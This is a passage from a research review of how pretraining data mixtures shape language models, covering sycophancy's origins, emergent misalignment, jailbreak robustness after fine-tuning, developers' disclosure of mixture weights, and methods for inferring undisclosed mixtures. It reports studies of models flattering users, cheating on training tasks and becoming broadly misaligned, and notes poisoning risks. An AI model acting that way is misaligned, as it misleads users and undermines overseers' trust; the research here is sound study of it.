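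| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Part of the gap closed because the second model improved, which the researchers attribute to the format of its earlier training data. The comparison was also uneven, since the first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an already post-trained model on the documents, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this difference in order may explain why their effect faded and the one Tice and colleagues found lasted.

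Minder and colleagues' models held up somewhat better. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all the models got worse, but those with early comments still led on both the constitution and the dilemmas. The models lost most of their resistance to jailbreaks, and direct harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material prevented most of the damage. None of these models went through reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of leading developers' training.

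Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that leading laboratories use techniques like the paper's in production, but that these techniques are not a complete solution once a model goes through production-scale post-training.

### Can pretraining affect how bad behaviour spreads?

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned examples didn't prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure with a 70-billion-parameter model. About 200 million tokens of documents presented cheating on training tasks as compatible with good behaviour, but they didn't stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned after it learned to cheat.

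*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) contains a rare direct test of a mixture fraction. It uses small models and artificial tasks, each of which has an "aligned" and a "misaligned" way to answer. The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, trained every model to give aligned answers, and then fine-tuned each one to give misaligned answers on a single task. For the hardest task, the spread of this change to other tasks, relative to its strength on the fine-tuned task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the misaligned share of pretraining increased. The mixture thus left a difference that alignment training didn't remove and that appeared only after later fine-tuning. It is unknown whether anything similar happens with web text.

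### Where does sycophancy come from?

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or give in to their opinions, is a useful test case because many researchers attribute it to preference training, on the grounds that people reward replies that agree with them. Two studies from late 2026 tracked sycophancy through the training of open models, and both found that most of it was present before preference training.

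Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models after each stage of training. Higher scores in the table mean more sycophancy.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
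| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

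Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence against the usual explanation, at least for these models, but weaker evidence that pretraining is responsible. On advice, supervised fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points. On opinions, the base models scored 71% or 72%, but guessing between the two options would already give about 50%. Base models also tend to answer incoherently, and the researchers discarded many of those replies before scoring. The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% in OLMo 3, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers.

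Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at pretraining much more closely, using 741 saved checkpoints from 30 models' training histories. They avoided incoherent answers by writing the assistant's first answer themselves. In one case, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and the assistant has already called this wrong. The user then either says the act was acceptable or makes a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model changes its verdict after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

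In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction examples entered the mixture. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, it stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. The timing suggests that text showing an assistant responding to users makes a model more likely to yield, whichever stage it appears in. But nobody varied the amount of that text while holding the rest of training fixed, and a new stage usually brings a new learning rate as well as new data. Apertus's pretraining mixture also included some instruction-style text, but the difference did not rise comparably during that stage.

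Huang and Cai then found that post-training clearly had the larger influence on which questions a model gives in on. For Tülu 3 8B, knowing how the model behaved on each question after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting its final pattern, while knowing the pattern of another model built on the same base removed only 19%. Base models' patterns were generally poor predictors too. The pretraining mixture may help set how readily a model gives in on average, but it is little help in predicting which questions the finished model will give in on.

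### Changing the weights or changing the loss

On capabilities, researchers have at least a few fair comparisons between changing the data and changing the loss. For dispositions, the closest thing is an early experiment with very small models. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid three things: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line a reward R, and the researchers compared ordinary training with five ways of using it:

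- Filtering drops documents whose average reward is below a threshold.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each segment by exp(R/β), where β sets how strongly the reward counts.
- Advantage-weighted regression does something similar, but compares the reward with the model's own running estimate of it.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in a bad segment instead of raising it.
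- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of every segment, and asks for "good" text when the model is in use.

Reward-weighted regression acts like a filter whose weights vary smoothly instead of being zero or one. If R is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic and β is 1 (an illustrative value), a sentence with a 90% chance of being toxic counts about 41% as much as a clean one. Filtering and reward-weighted regression therefore change the effective weights but not the prediction task, which unlikelihood and conditional training do change.

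Conditional training worked best overall. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved the models' abilities on language tasks. The formula for the ideal model suggests that this is because labels identify each kind of text, so the model can learn from the bad text without blending it into its predictions for the good. Filtering came first or second at avoiding the unwanted content in all three tasks, but reduced general ability the most on two of them. The two regression methods helped only slightly, and unlikelihood did well on toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks.

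Filtering and reward-weighted regression both reweight text, but they ended up near opposite ends of the ranking, so the ranking doesn't divide neatly between methods that change the data and methods that change the loss. Starting early also helped. For personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used throughout, 0.0018 when used only for the second half of the data, and 0.0023 when used only for the last tenth.

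In later work, Minder and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, keeping the same documents and comments but removing the loss on the harmful documents themselves. Adherence to the constitution fell almost to the level of an ordinary model, even though the harmful text was still in the input and only its loss weight had changed. Apparently the comments work better when the model also learns to predict the harmful text they respond to.

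*Value Drifts* (2025) separates the effects of data and algorithms in post-training. It reports that supervised fine-tuning generally sets the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express, and that preference training rarely changes them much. When the preference data was designed to shift those values, different training algorithms produced different results from the same data. The loss can therefore matter for dispositions, but these results don't show how its influence compares with that of the pretraining mixture.

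There is almost no direct evidence for or against the claim that mixture weights shape a model's dispositions more than the loss function does. The existing evidence comes mainly from Korbak and colleagues' 2023 models, which were far too small to be assistants, and from properties that a program can detect in a line of text, such as toxic words and badly formatted code. These properties are very different from deception or sycophancy. No one appears to have trained larger models on the same documents, changed either the weights of ordinary domains or the loss function, and measured such dispositions after full post-training.

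## What do developers disclose, and what would a full statement contain?

Outsiders need the mixture weights before they can work out how a commercial model's mixture affected its behaviour. Some companies published these weights a few years ago, but hardly any do now.

### From a table to a sentence

Meta's Llama models show the change within one company. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first of them, LLaMA, has a mixture table much like GPT-3's. The table lists seven sources, each with a weight, a size on disk and a number of epochs. Common Crawl made up 67% of the mixture, C4 15%, and code, Wikipedia and books 4.5% each. Meta trained the largest LLaMA models for 2.45 epochs on Wikipedia and 1.10 on Common Crawl, so a Wikipedia token counted about 2.2 times as much as a Common Crawl token.

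In the Llama 2 paper, five months later, Meta gave a total of 2 trillion tokens and mentioned that it had upsampled the most factual sources, but didn't name them or say by how much. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta published four rounded shares of a 15.6-trillion-token run: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. A reader can calculate from these shares that the model saw about 2.7 trillion tokens of code, but not whether that was one pass over a large collection or five over a small one. Meta also changed the mixture during the run, so four numbers can't fully describe it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

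Other leading developers disclose even less in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the card for o3, a 2025 reasoning model. That card lists information that is publicly available on the internet, information from third-party partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. DeepSeek's more recent card for V4 lists only public internet data and licensed data.

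The summary that OpenAI published under a California law in force since January 2026 is about as general. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), it lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data.

These categories describe how a company obtained its text, which is a poor way to divide it into domains. "Publicly available" covers research papers, recipes, computer code and comment sections. Even with exact weights for such categories, a reader could infer little about what the model learned.

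### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each had disclosed about its flagship model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two years aren't strictly comparable because the researchers made many indicators stricter and 55 of the 100 were new.

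Five indicators cover the training data: its size, its languages, its domains, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Companies earned 15% of the available points here, the lowest result for any major group of indicators. Eight of the 13 companies earned none: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for size. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned two, including one for size, and IBM earned all five.

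At most two companies can therefore have scored on "data domain composition", the indicator closest to mixture weights. IBM did, and Writer may have. To score, a company only had to list the main domains in more detail than "internet data" and give their proportions to one significant figure. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* records that AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers overall, entered "Not Disclosed".

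IBM's answer, published in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, is 40% finance and business, 10% news and politics, 9% lifestyle, 7% each for code, entertainment, and education and science, 6% health, 4% technology and 10% other. IBM adds that the percentages count documents before tokenization and before any subsampling for data mixtures, so they describe the data IBM collected rather than the mixture its model trained on.

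Code makes up 7% of IBM's documents, but the best disclosure in the Index is compatible with very different shares of training tokens. The following lengths and sampling rates are hypothetical. If code files were three times as long as other documents and IBM sampled them twice as often, code would make up 31% of training tokens. If code files were half as long as other documents and IBM sampled everything equally, code would make up less than 4%.

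The Index also has a "model objectives" indicator, which a company meets by clearly describing the learning objective at each stage of training. Roughly half the companies disclose their training stages and objectives. Domain composition is a separate indicator, so a company can earn the point for its objectives without disclosing any mixture weights. None of the 34 indicators on how companies build their models specifically covers sampling weights or the number of passes over each source.

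Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits, such as the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage companies from describing their data. They also point out that such pressures can't explain why IBM scored on every indicator about building its model while Midjourney and Mistral scored on none. They conclude that much of the variation is due to each company's own choices.

### What California and the European Union require

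California's AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state. It requires them to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering at least twelve items. Most concern where the data came from and whose rights it might affect, such as whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. Four items come closer to the mixture:

- the number of data points in the datasets, which developers may give as a general range;
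- how the datasets further the intended purpose of the system;
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose;
- the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

None of these requires developers to disclose sampling weights, the number of passes over the data, or a schedule of training stages. A date of first use might show that a dataset was added late, but not how heavily it was weighted after that.

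The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. Providers must name their main public datasets, describe their web crawlers, and list the internet domains they scraped most, normally the top 10% by amount of content. They must also describe any licensed, user-generated and synthetic data, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

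The template offers three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens and Olmo 3's roughly 6 trillion both fall in the middle range. The template has no field for each source's share of training, repetition, or the order of stages.

Olmo 3 also shows how much the missing fields matter. Mathematical web pages from FineMath made up 0.37% of its pool of available text but 2.56% of its pretraining mixture, and code made up 1.5% of the pool but 6.9% of the mixture. A developer that trained on the same pool in its natural proportions could make nearly the same disclosures under either law, even though FineMath's share of the mixture would be only about a seventh as large.

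### Are developers complying?

The EU obligation took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. It assessed five summaries from other developers, mostly in the open-source community. Four passed, with the summary for the Swiss model Apertus getting the highest marks, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

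The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so some missing summaries are not yet violations.

xAI sued to block California's AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. In early March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that this was not a ruling that the law is constitutional.

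xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, dates xAI's opening brief to 15 May. California replied on 15 July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it makes developers give consumers facts that help them choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal was still pending in late October, and the law remains in force meanwhile. Whichever side wins, the case won't bring out any mixture weights, since AB 2013 doesn't require them.

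### The case for keeping weights secret

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Mixture weights fit that description better than most facts about training data. Finding them can take hundreds of small training runs, but a competitor with the same public datasets could skip that search by copying one page of numbers. Data can also account for much of a model's cost. According to IBM figures quoted by Wan and colleagues, Granite 3 8B cost $10 million in total, including $4 million for data processing, twice the cost of the final pretraining run.

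Judge Bernal accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI hadn't shown that its datasets or processing methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. A developer might more easily show this for mixture weights that only it had paid to find. The present laws don't require developers to disclose mixture weights, which perhaps have the strongest claim to secrecy.

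Disclosing mixture weights could also create a security risk, because someone who wants to plant text in a future model's training data would benefit from knowing which sources its developer repeats most.

It is uncertain how much a competitor would gain from published weights. The best weights depend on the filters, the model size, the length of the run and the outer objective, so a copied table could be far from optimal for a different pipeline. The Allen Institute for AI published its full recipe and still presents Olmo 3 as the strongest fully open base model, but it is a non-profit and has less to lose from imitation. IBM disclosed more than any other company in the Index, but the proportions it gave were from before mixing. Perhaps it considers the mixture sensitive, or it just answered the question it was asked.

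A developer could keep its exact mixture weights from competitors without keeping them from everyone. IBM gave an outside auditor, Schellman, access to its training data for a certification audit. A developer could likewise show an auditor its exact weights and publish rounded ones, or publish the exact weights once the model has been replaced. These options wouldn't satisfy a company that is mainly worried about a copyright lawsuit, but that worry is about which works it used rather than how heavily it weighted them.

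### Contents without reasons

Orr thinks that even much more detailed disclosure wouldn't be enough, because knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why a developer chose those contents. Without the reasons, the people affected can't easily contest the choice. Developers make these decisions piecemeal, then document them as one orderly process. For example, Orr points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions.

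The same applies to mixtures. The natural distribution reflects which pages the crawler happened to prioritize, so it is not the neutral default it appears to be. The reason for a weight can also change how it should be interpreted. For example, literature's weight in Olmix partly reflected a shortage of more useful text.

However, the summaries Orr criticises barely describe the data's contents, so they are a weak test of what disclosing contents alone can achieve. Exact weights would reveal some of a developer's judgement even without stated reasons. If a run repeats a source seven times, somebody, or some search procedure, preferred it to the alternatives. Reasons are also hard to check without numbers. A company could truthfully explain that it emphasises reliable sources, as Meta did for Llama 2, but readers still couldn't tell whether those sources made up 5% of the training text or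 50%.

### Olmo 3 as a worked example

*Olmo 3* comes close to a full statement because it gives both numbers and reasons. The Allen Institute also released the training data and code, so readers can check the tables against the data. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, which went through three stages: pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a long-context stage of 50 billion that taught it to handle documents of up to about 65,000 tokens.

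For pretraining, *Olmo 3* gives the size of each source in the pool and in the mixture. Dividing a source's size in the mixture by its size in the pool gives the average number of passes over that source.

| Source | Pool | Pretraining mixture | Weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
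| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| FineMath | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A token of code in the pool therefore counted about 5.4 times as much as a token of Common Crawl, and a token from an academic PDF about 1.5 times as much.

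The averages conceal a lot, especially for Common Crawl. The developers sorted its pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels, which makes 480 groups. For each topic they then drew a curve that sets how often the run uses pages of each quality. The curve has to meet three conditions:

1. Its average must give the topic the share that the mixture search had chosen.
2. The topics together must supply the number of tokens planned for the run.
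3. No page may appear more than seven times, a limit the developers set by experiment.

In the plotted example, the run drops the worst 40% of pages and uses the best 5% seven times. If pages across the whole topic were used once on average, that top 5% would supply 35% of the topic's training text (0.05 × 7 = 0.35). Two pages in the same row of the mixture table can therefore have weights of zero and seven.

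Earlier filtering and deduplication had already changed what the row contains. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about length, symbols, internal repetition, spam and language cut these to about 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies, the developers kept the most recently crawled page. They searched for near-copies within 32 separate parts of the corpus, so some copies in different parts probably remain. A last step deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, such as page headers, which removed another 14% of the text. The developers removed as many duplicates as they could, then repeated text according to its quality.

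The later stages used very different mixtures. The next table groups the sources by kind of text. Two thirds of the long-context stage reused the midtraining mixture, and the calculation assumes the proportions stayed the same.

| Kind of text | Pretraining | Midtraining | Long-context stage | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% | 18.1% | 74.8% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% | 37.2% | 13.6% |
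| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% | 13.2% | 7.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.4% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Questions and answers | none | 13.9% | 9.2% | 0.30% |
| Worked reasoning | none | 8.3% | 5.5% | 0.18% |
| Instruction examples | none | 6.1% | 4.0% | 0.13% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | none | none | 0.04% |

The weight of a domain over the whole run is its average weight across the stages, with each stage counted by its length. If stage s has R_s tokens and gives domain k a weight of w_ks, then

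W_k = Σₛ R_s · w_ks / Σₛ R_s

The PDFs supplied 805 billion tokens in pretraining and 5 billion in midtraining. In the long-context stage, they supplied 8.9 billion as ordinary documents, 8.0 billion with synthetic exercises inserted, and about 1.6 billion through the reused midtraining mixture. In total, they supplied 828.6 billion of the 6.08 trillion tokens, or 13.6%.

This is the same figure as for pretraining alone, so the whole-run weight doesn't show that PDFs fell to 5% and then rose to 37% at the end. Instruction examples are a more serious case because they look negligible at 0.13% of the run but were 6% of midtraining, the stage in which Huang and Cai saw this model become much more likely to give in to a user's opinion. The stage columns are more informative than the whole-run column because the order of the data can change what a model learns even when the totals are equal.

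*Olmo 3* also gives reasons for its midtraining mixture. Before settling on it, the developers trained on two lopsided versions. One dropped the questions, answers and instruction examples in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored 3.5 points higher than the final mixture on mathematics and 4.4 higher on code, but 7.2 lower on generative question answering. The other did the opposite, and lost about 30 points on mathematics while gaining almost nothing on question answering. These results let readers see what the developers gave up and judge whether the choice was right.

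Some of the reasons are mundane. For web pages in midtraining, the developers used the natural topic proportions because the optimised ones brought no improvement and were harder to implement. In one round of the mixture search, they fixed the split between web text and code at 75% to 25% and searched only for the best balance of programming languages. The orderly accounts Orr complains about usually omit such details.

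Even this statement has gaps. According to a footnote in *Olmo 3*, its document counts include only unique documents, but the code row lists 526 million documents from a pool of 167 million. That count apparently includes copies, so it doesn't show how many different documents the model saw. The larger, 32-billion-parameter model needs its own statement because no single sequence of weighted losses produced it. Its developers stopped pretraining at about 5.5 trillion tokens, ran midtraining twice with different random seeds, and merged the two results, which improved its scores.

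### What a reviewer needs

With the following, a reviewer could reconstruct how much each kind of text counted in training:

- **Domain definitions.** The rule that assigns a text to a domain, and the number of tokens available in each. Kinds of text are more useful than ways of obtaining it.
- **Weights for every stage, in order.** Each stage's length and learning rate belong here too, along with any merging of models.
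- **Repetition.** The average number of passes over each domain, and how passes vary within it if the developer repeats better pages more often.
- **Deduplication and filter rules.** How similar two texts must be to count as copies, how much of the corpus the search covers at once, which copy survives, and what share of each domain every filter removes.
- **Loss masks and multipliers.** Which tokens the loss leaves out, and any loss weight on the rest.
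- **The outer objective.** The tests or judgements that decided the weights, any limits on the search, and any weights that somebody set by hand.

Masks and multipliers are easy to forget because they don't appear in a table of tokens. If c_ks is the fraction of a domain's tokens that count in the loss at stage s, and m_ks is their loss weight, the domain's share of the objective is proportional to

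Σₛ R_s · w_ks · c_ks · m_ks

Suppose a developer used Olmo 3's midtraining mixture but, within the instruction examples, counted only the assistant's replies in the loss. If the replies made up half of the tokens in those examples, the examples would be 6.1% of the text but 3.1% of the objective. Loss weights can have a much larger effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, mathematics supplied 9.9% of the tokens that counted in the loss, and a loss weight of seven raised its share of the objective to 43.6%.

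The weights don't need many digits, but a developer should round them to significant figures rather than whole percentage points. The documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training made up about 0.09% of all tokens, which would be zero in whole percentage points.

Banking offers a precedent for this kind of review in SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency on models that US banks use for decisions such as lending. The agencies expected banks to document a model's purpose, theory and assumptions, and to assess the quality and relevance of the data behind it. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and where it fails, and people independent of the developers had to check the model. When a bank bought a model, the agencies expected the seller to explain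 its design and supply evidence from its development, though they accepted that some details might stay proprietary. By that standard, "next-token cross-entropy on publicly available and licensed data" would be a very thin description of a model's assumptions and data. The bank's own staff and its supervisors do the reviewing, so a language model developer could meet a similar standard for its mixture weights without showing them to competitors.

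## Can outsiders recover undisclosed weights?

Outsiders can estimate the rough shares of a few very different kinds of text, such as web pages, code and particular languages, if the developer has released the right files. They can't yet recover anything as detailed as GPT-3's mixture table for a commercial model. Researchers have looked for evidence in tokenizers, generated text, traces of particular datasets in that text, and model parameters.

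### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, which splits a body of text into single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours and merges it into a new token. It then recounts and merges again, often 100,000 times or more, and records the merges in order. The order is informative about the text because each merged pair must have been the most common one at that moment. A semicolon followed by a line break is rare in prose but common in code, and GPT-4o's tokenizer merged that pair at step 52.

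Suppose a tokenizer's training text is a mixture of English prose and code, with these (invented) frequencies:

| Pair | Per 1,000 bytes of English | Per 1,000 bytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| semicolon, line break | 0 | 10 |
| t, h | 12 | 4 |
| n, d | 9 | 2 |
| two equals signs | 0 | 5 |

Let x be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair before "th", then 10x ≥ 12(1 − x) + 4x, so x is at least 67%. If it merged "nd" before the equals signs, then 9(1 − x) + 2x ≥ 5x, so x is at most 75%. Together, these two comparisons place the share of code between 67% and 75%.

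In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to as many as 30,000 merges and 116 kinds of text. They count pairs in their own samples of each kind, so no set of shares satisfies every inequality exactly. Their method therefore allows violations but penalizes them, and uses a linear program (a standard calculation for problems with linear constraints) to find the shares with the lowest total penalty.

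They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five categories, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for natural languages, 0.06 for programming languages and 1.3 for English domains such as books and web pages. Random guesses were off by about 20 points. The method depends on having sample text similar to the tokenizer's training data. When the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

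They then applied it to commercial tokenizers, many of which are public so that customers can estimate their bills. The rest of the text in each row is academic writing and Wikipedia.

| Tokenizer | Code | English web pages | Books | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 83.6% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 27.3% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 20.7% | 7.4% | 39.0% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 12.7% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
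| LLaMA | 19.2% | 11.3% | 23.1% | 31.7% |

These are shares of the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. LLaMA's published pretraining mixture is very different, with 82% web pages and 4.5% each of books and code. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different selection of text. However, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA's own pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer. Both could be right if Meta sampled the same collection in different proportions. Some of the difference may also come from error in the method, which was much less accurate on tokenizers that, like LLaMA's, start from characters instead of bytes.

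Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's, so neither tokenizer reflects a change of mixture between the two models. Llama 3's tokenizer takes its first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adds 27,744. The added merges suggest that they were learned from text that was 48.5% non-English, while Meta reports that other languages made up 8% of Llama 3's pretraining data. Meta presumably wanted the extra tokens for languages that the OpenAI tokenizer handled badly. A tokenizer may therefore reflect what a developer wanted the vocabulary to cover more than what the model trained on.

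A developer can prevent this by keeping the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3. Publishing the vocabulary without the merge list might also work, since *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a trained tokenizer doesn't need the list, but Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild it if the vocabulary is still in order of creation. Scrambling the order wouldn't hide everything, because *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) finds that rare tokens, not merge order, are the best evidence of whether a particular dataset was in the training text.

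### Classifying what a model writes

A base model, which has had no post-training, tends to produce text like its training data when it has little prompt to follow. The mixture weights act as an ideal model's prior over domains, and without context the prior is all it has to go on. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, try to read that prior in four steps:

1. They train a small classifier on 5,000 documents from each domain.
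2. They measure its mistakes on documents whose domain they know. The entry Cᵢⱼ of a matrix C is the average probability that the classifier gives to domain j when the text really comes from domain i.
3. They have the model generate text from neutral prompts, and average the classifier's probabilities over all of it to get a list of shares, p.
4. They look for the true shares π that would have produced p, by solving Cᵀπ = p as closely as possible with shares that are non-negative and sum to one.

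Suppose the classifier gives web text a 90% probability of being web text and 10% of being code, and gives code 20% and 80%. It labels a model's output 76% web and 24% code. If π is the true web share, then

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76

which gives π = 0.8. The model's output is 80% web text and 20% code. The raw count put web text too low because the classifier mistook more web text for code than code for web text.

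The correction becomes unstable when domains look alike. If a classifier assigns C code a 55% probability of being C and C++ code a 45% probability, an average of 0.53 implies that 80% of the output is C, while an average of 0.51 implies 60%. An error of 0.02 in the average therefore moves the estimate by 20 points, compared with only three points in the web and code example.

Luo and colleagues score an estimate by its overlap with the true mixture. They calculate the overlap as 100% minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights. The overlap was 94.3% for LLaMA-65B over six domains, between 62% and 66% for three models trained on 17 domains of the Pile, and 30% for StarCoder, which was trained on 87 programming languages. For StarCoder, the method estimated zero weight for Java and JavaScript, which together made up 23% of the mixture, and 27% for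 Python, which made up 9%.

Most general-purpose mixtures consist mainly of web text, which makes the 94% less impressive. The table compares the method with two guesses made without examining the model. The first is another model's published mixture (OLMo 1B's for LLaMA, and LLaMA's for the rest), and the second is all web text.

| Model | LLMSurgeon | Another model's mixture | All web text |
|---|---|---|---|
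| LLaMA-65B | 94.3% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| OLMo 1B | 94.5% | 90.7% | 81.1% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 86.4% | 89.2% | 76.9% |

For three of the five models, one of the two guesses beats the method. These models include Olmo 3, which is the fairest test because Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings before testing the method on it.

The correction for the classifier's mistakes also adds little when the domains are distinct. Without it, the overlap for LLaMA-65B was already 93.4%.

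Overlap also hides large errors on small domains. ArXiv papers and StackExchange posts each made up about 2.5% of LLaMA's mixture, but the method estimated less than 0.1% for both. It estimated Olmo 3's Wikipedia share at 8.3%, but the true figure is 0.04%. Someone who believed that estimate and knew how much Wikipedia text was available would conclude that the run had repeated it more than 130 times. Olmo 3 did repeat its best web pages, some of which probably read like encyclopedia articles.

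The researchers treated C4 and Common Crawl as a single domain because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl. When they separated the two, the overlap for LLaMA-7B fell from 95% to 42%. The method would probably be just as bad at separating GPT-3's two book collections.

The choice of prompt also matters. With prompts asking for explanatory writing, the overlap for OLMo 1B dropped from 94% to 23%, while Amber's rose from 79% to 92%. Neutral prompts were the most reliable overall, but an outsider studying an undisclosed mixture can't check that choice against the true weights.

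Unusual mixtures may be the hardest to recover. Luo and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models on different mixtures of seven domains. The overlap between the recovered and true mixtures was 88% for a mixture that was mostly web text, 76% for a balanced one and 50% for one that was 70% books. They attribute the 50% result to similarities between books and other domains.

### Fingerprints of particular datasets

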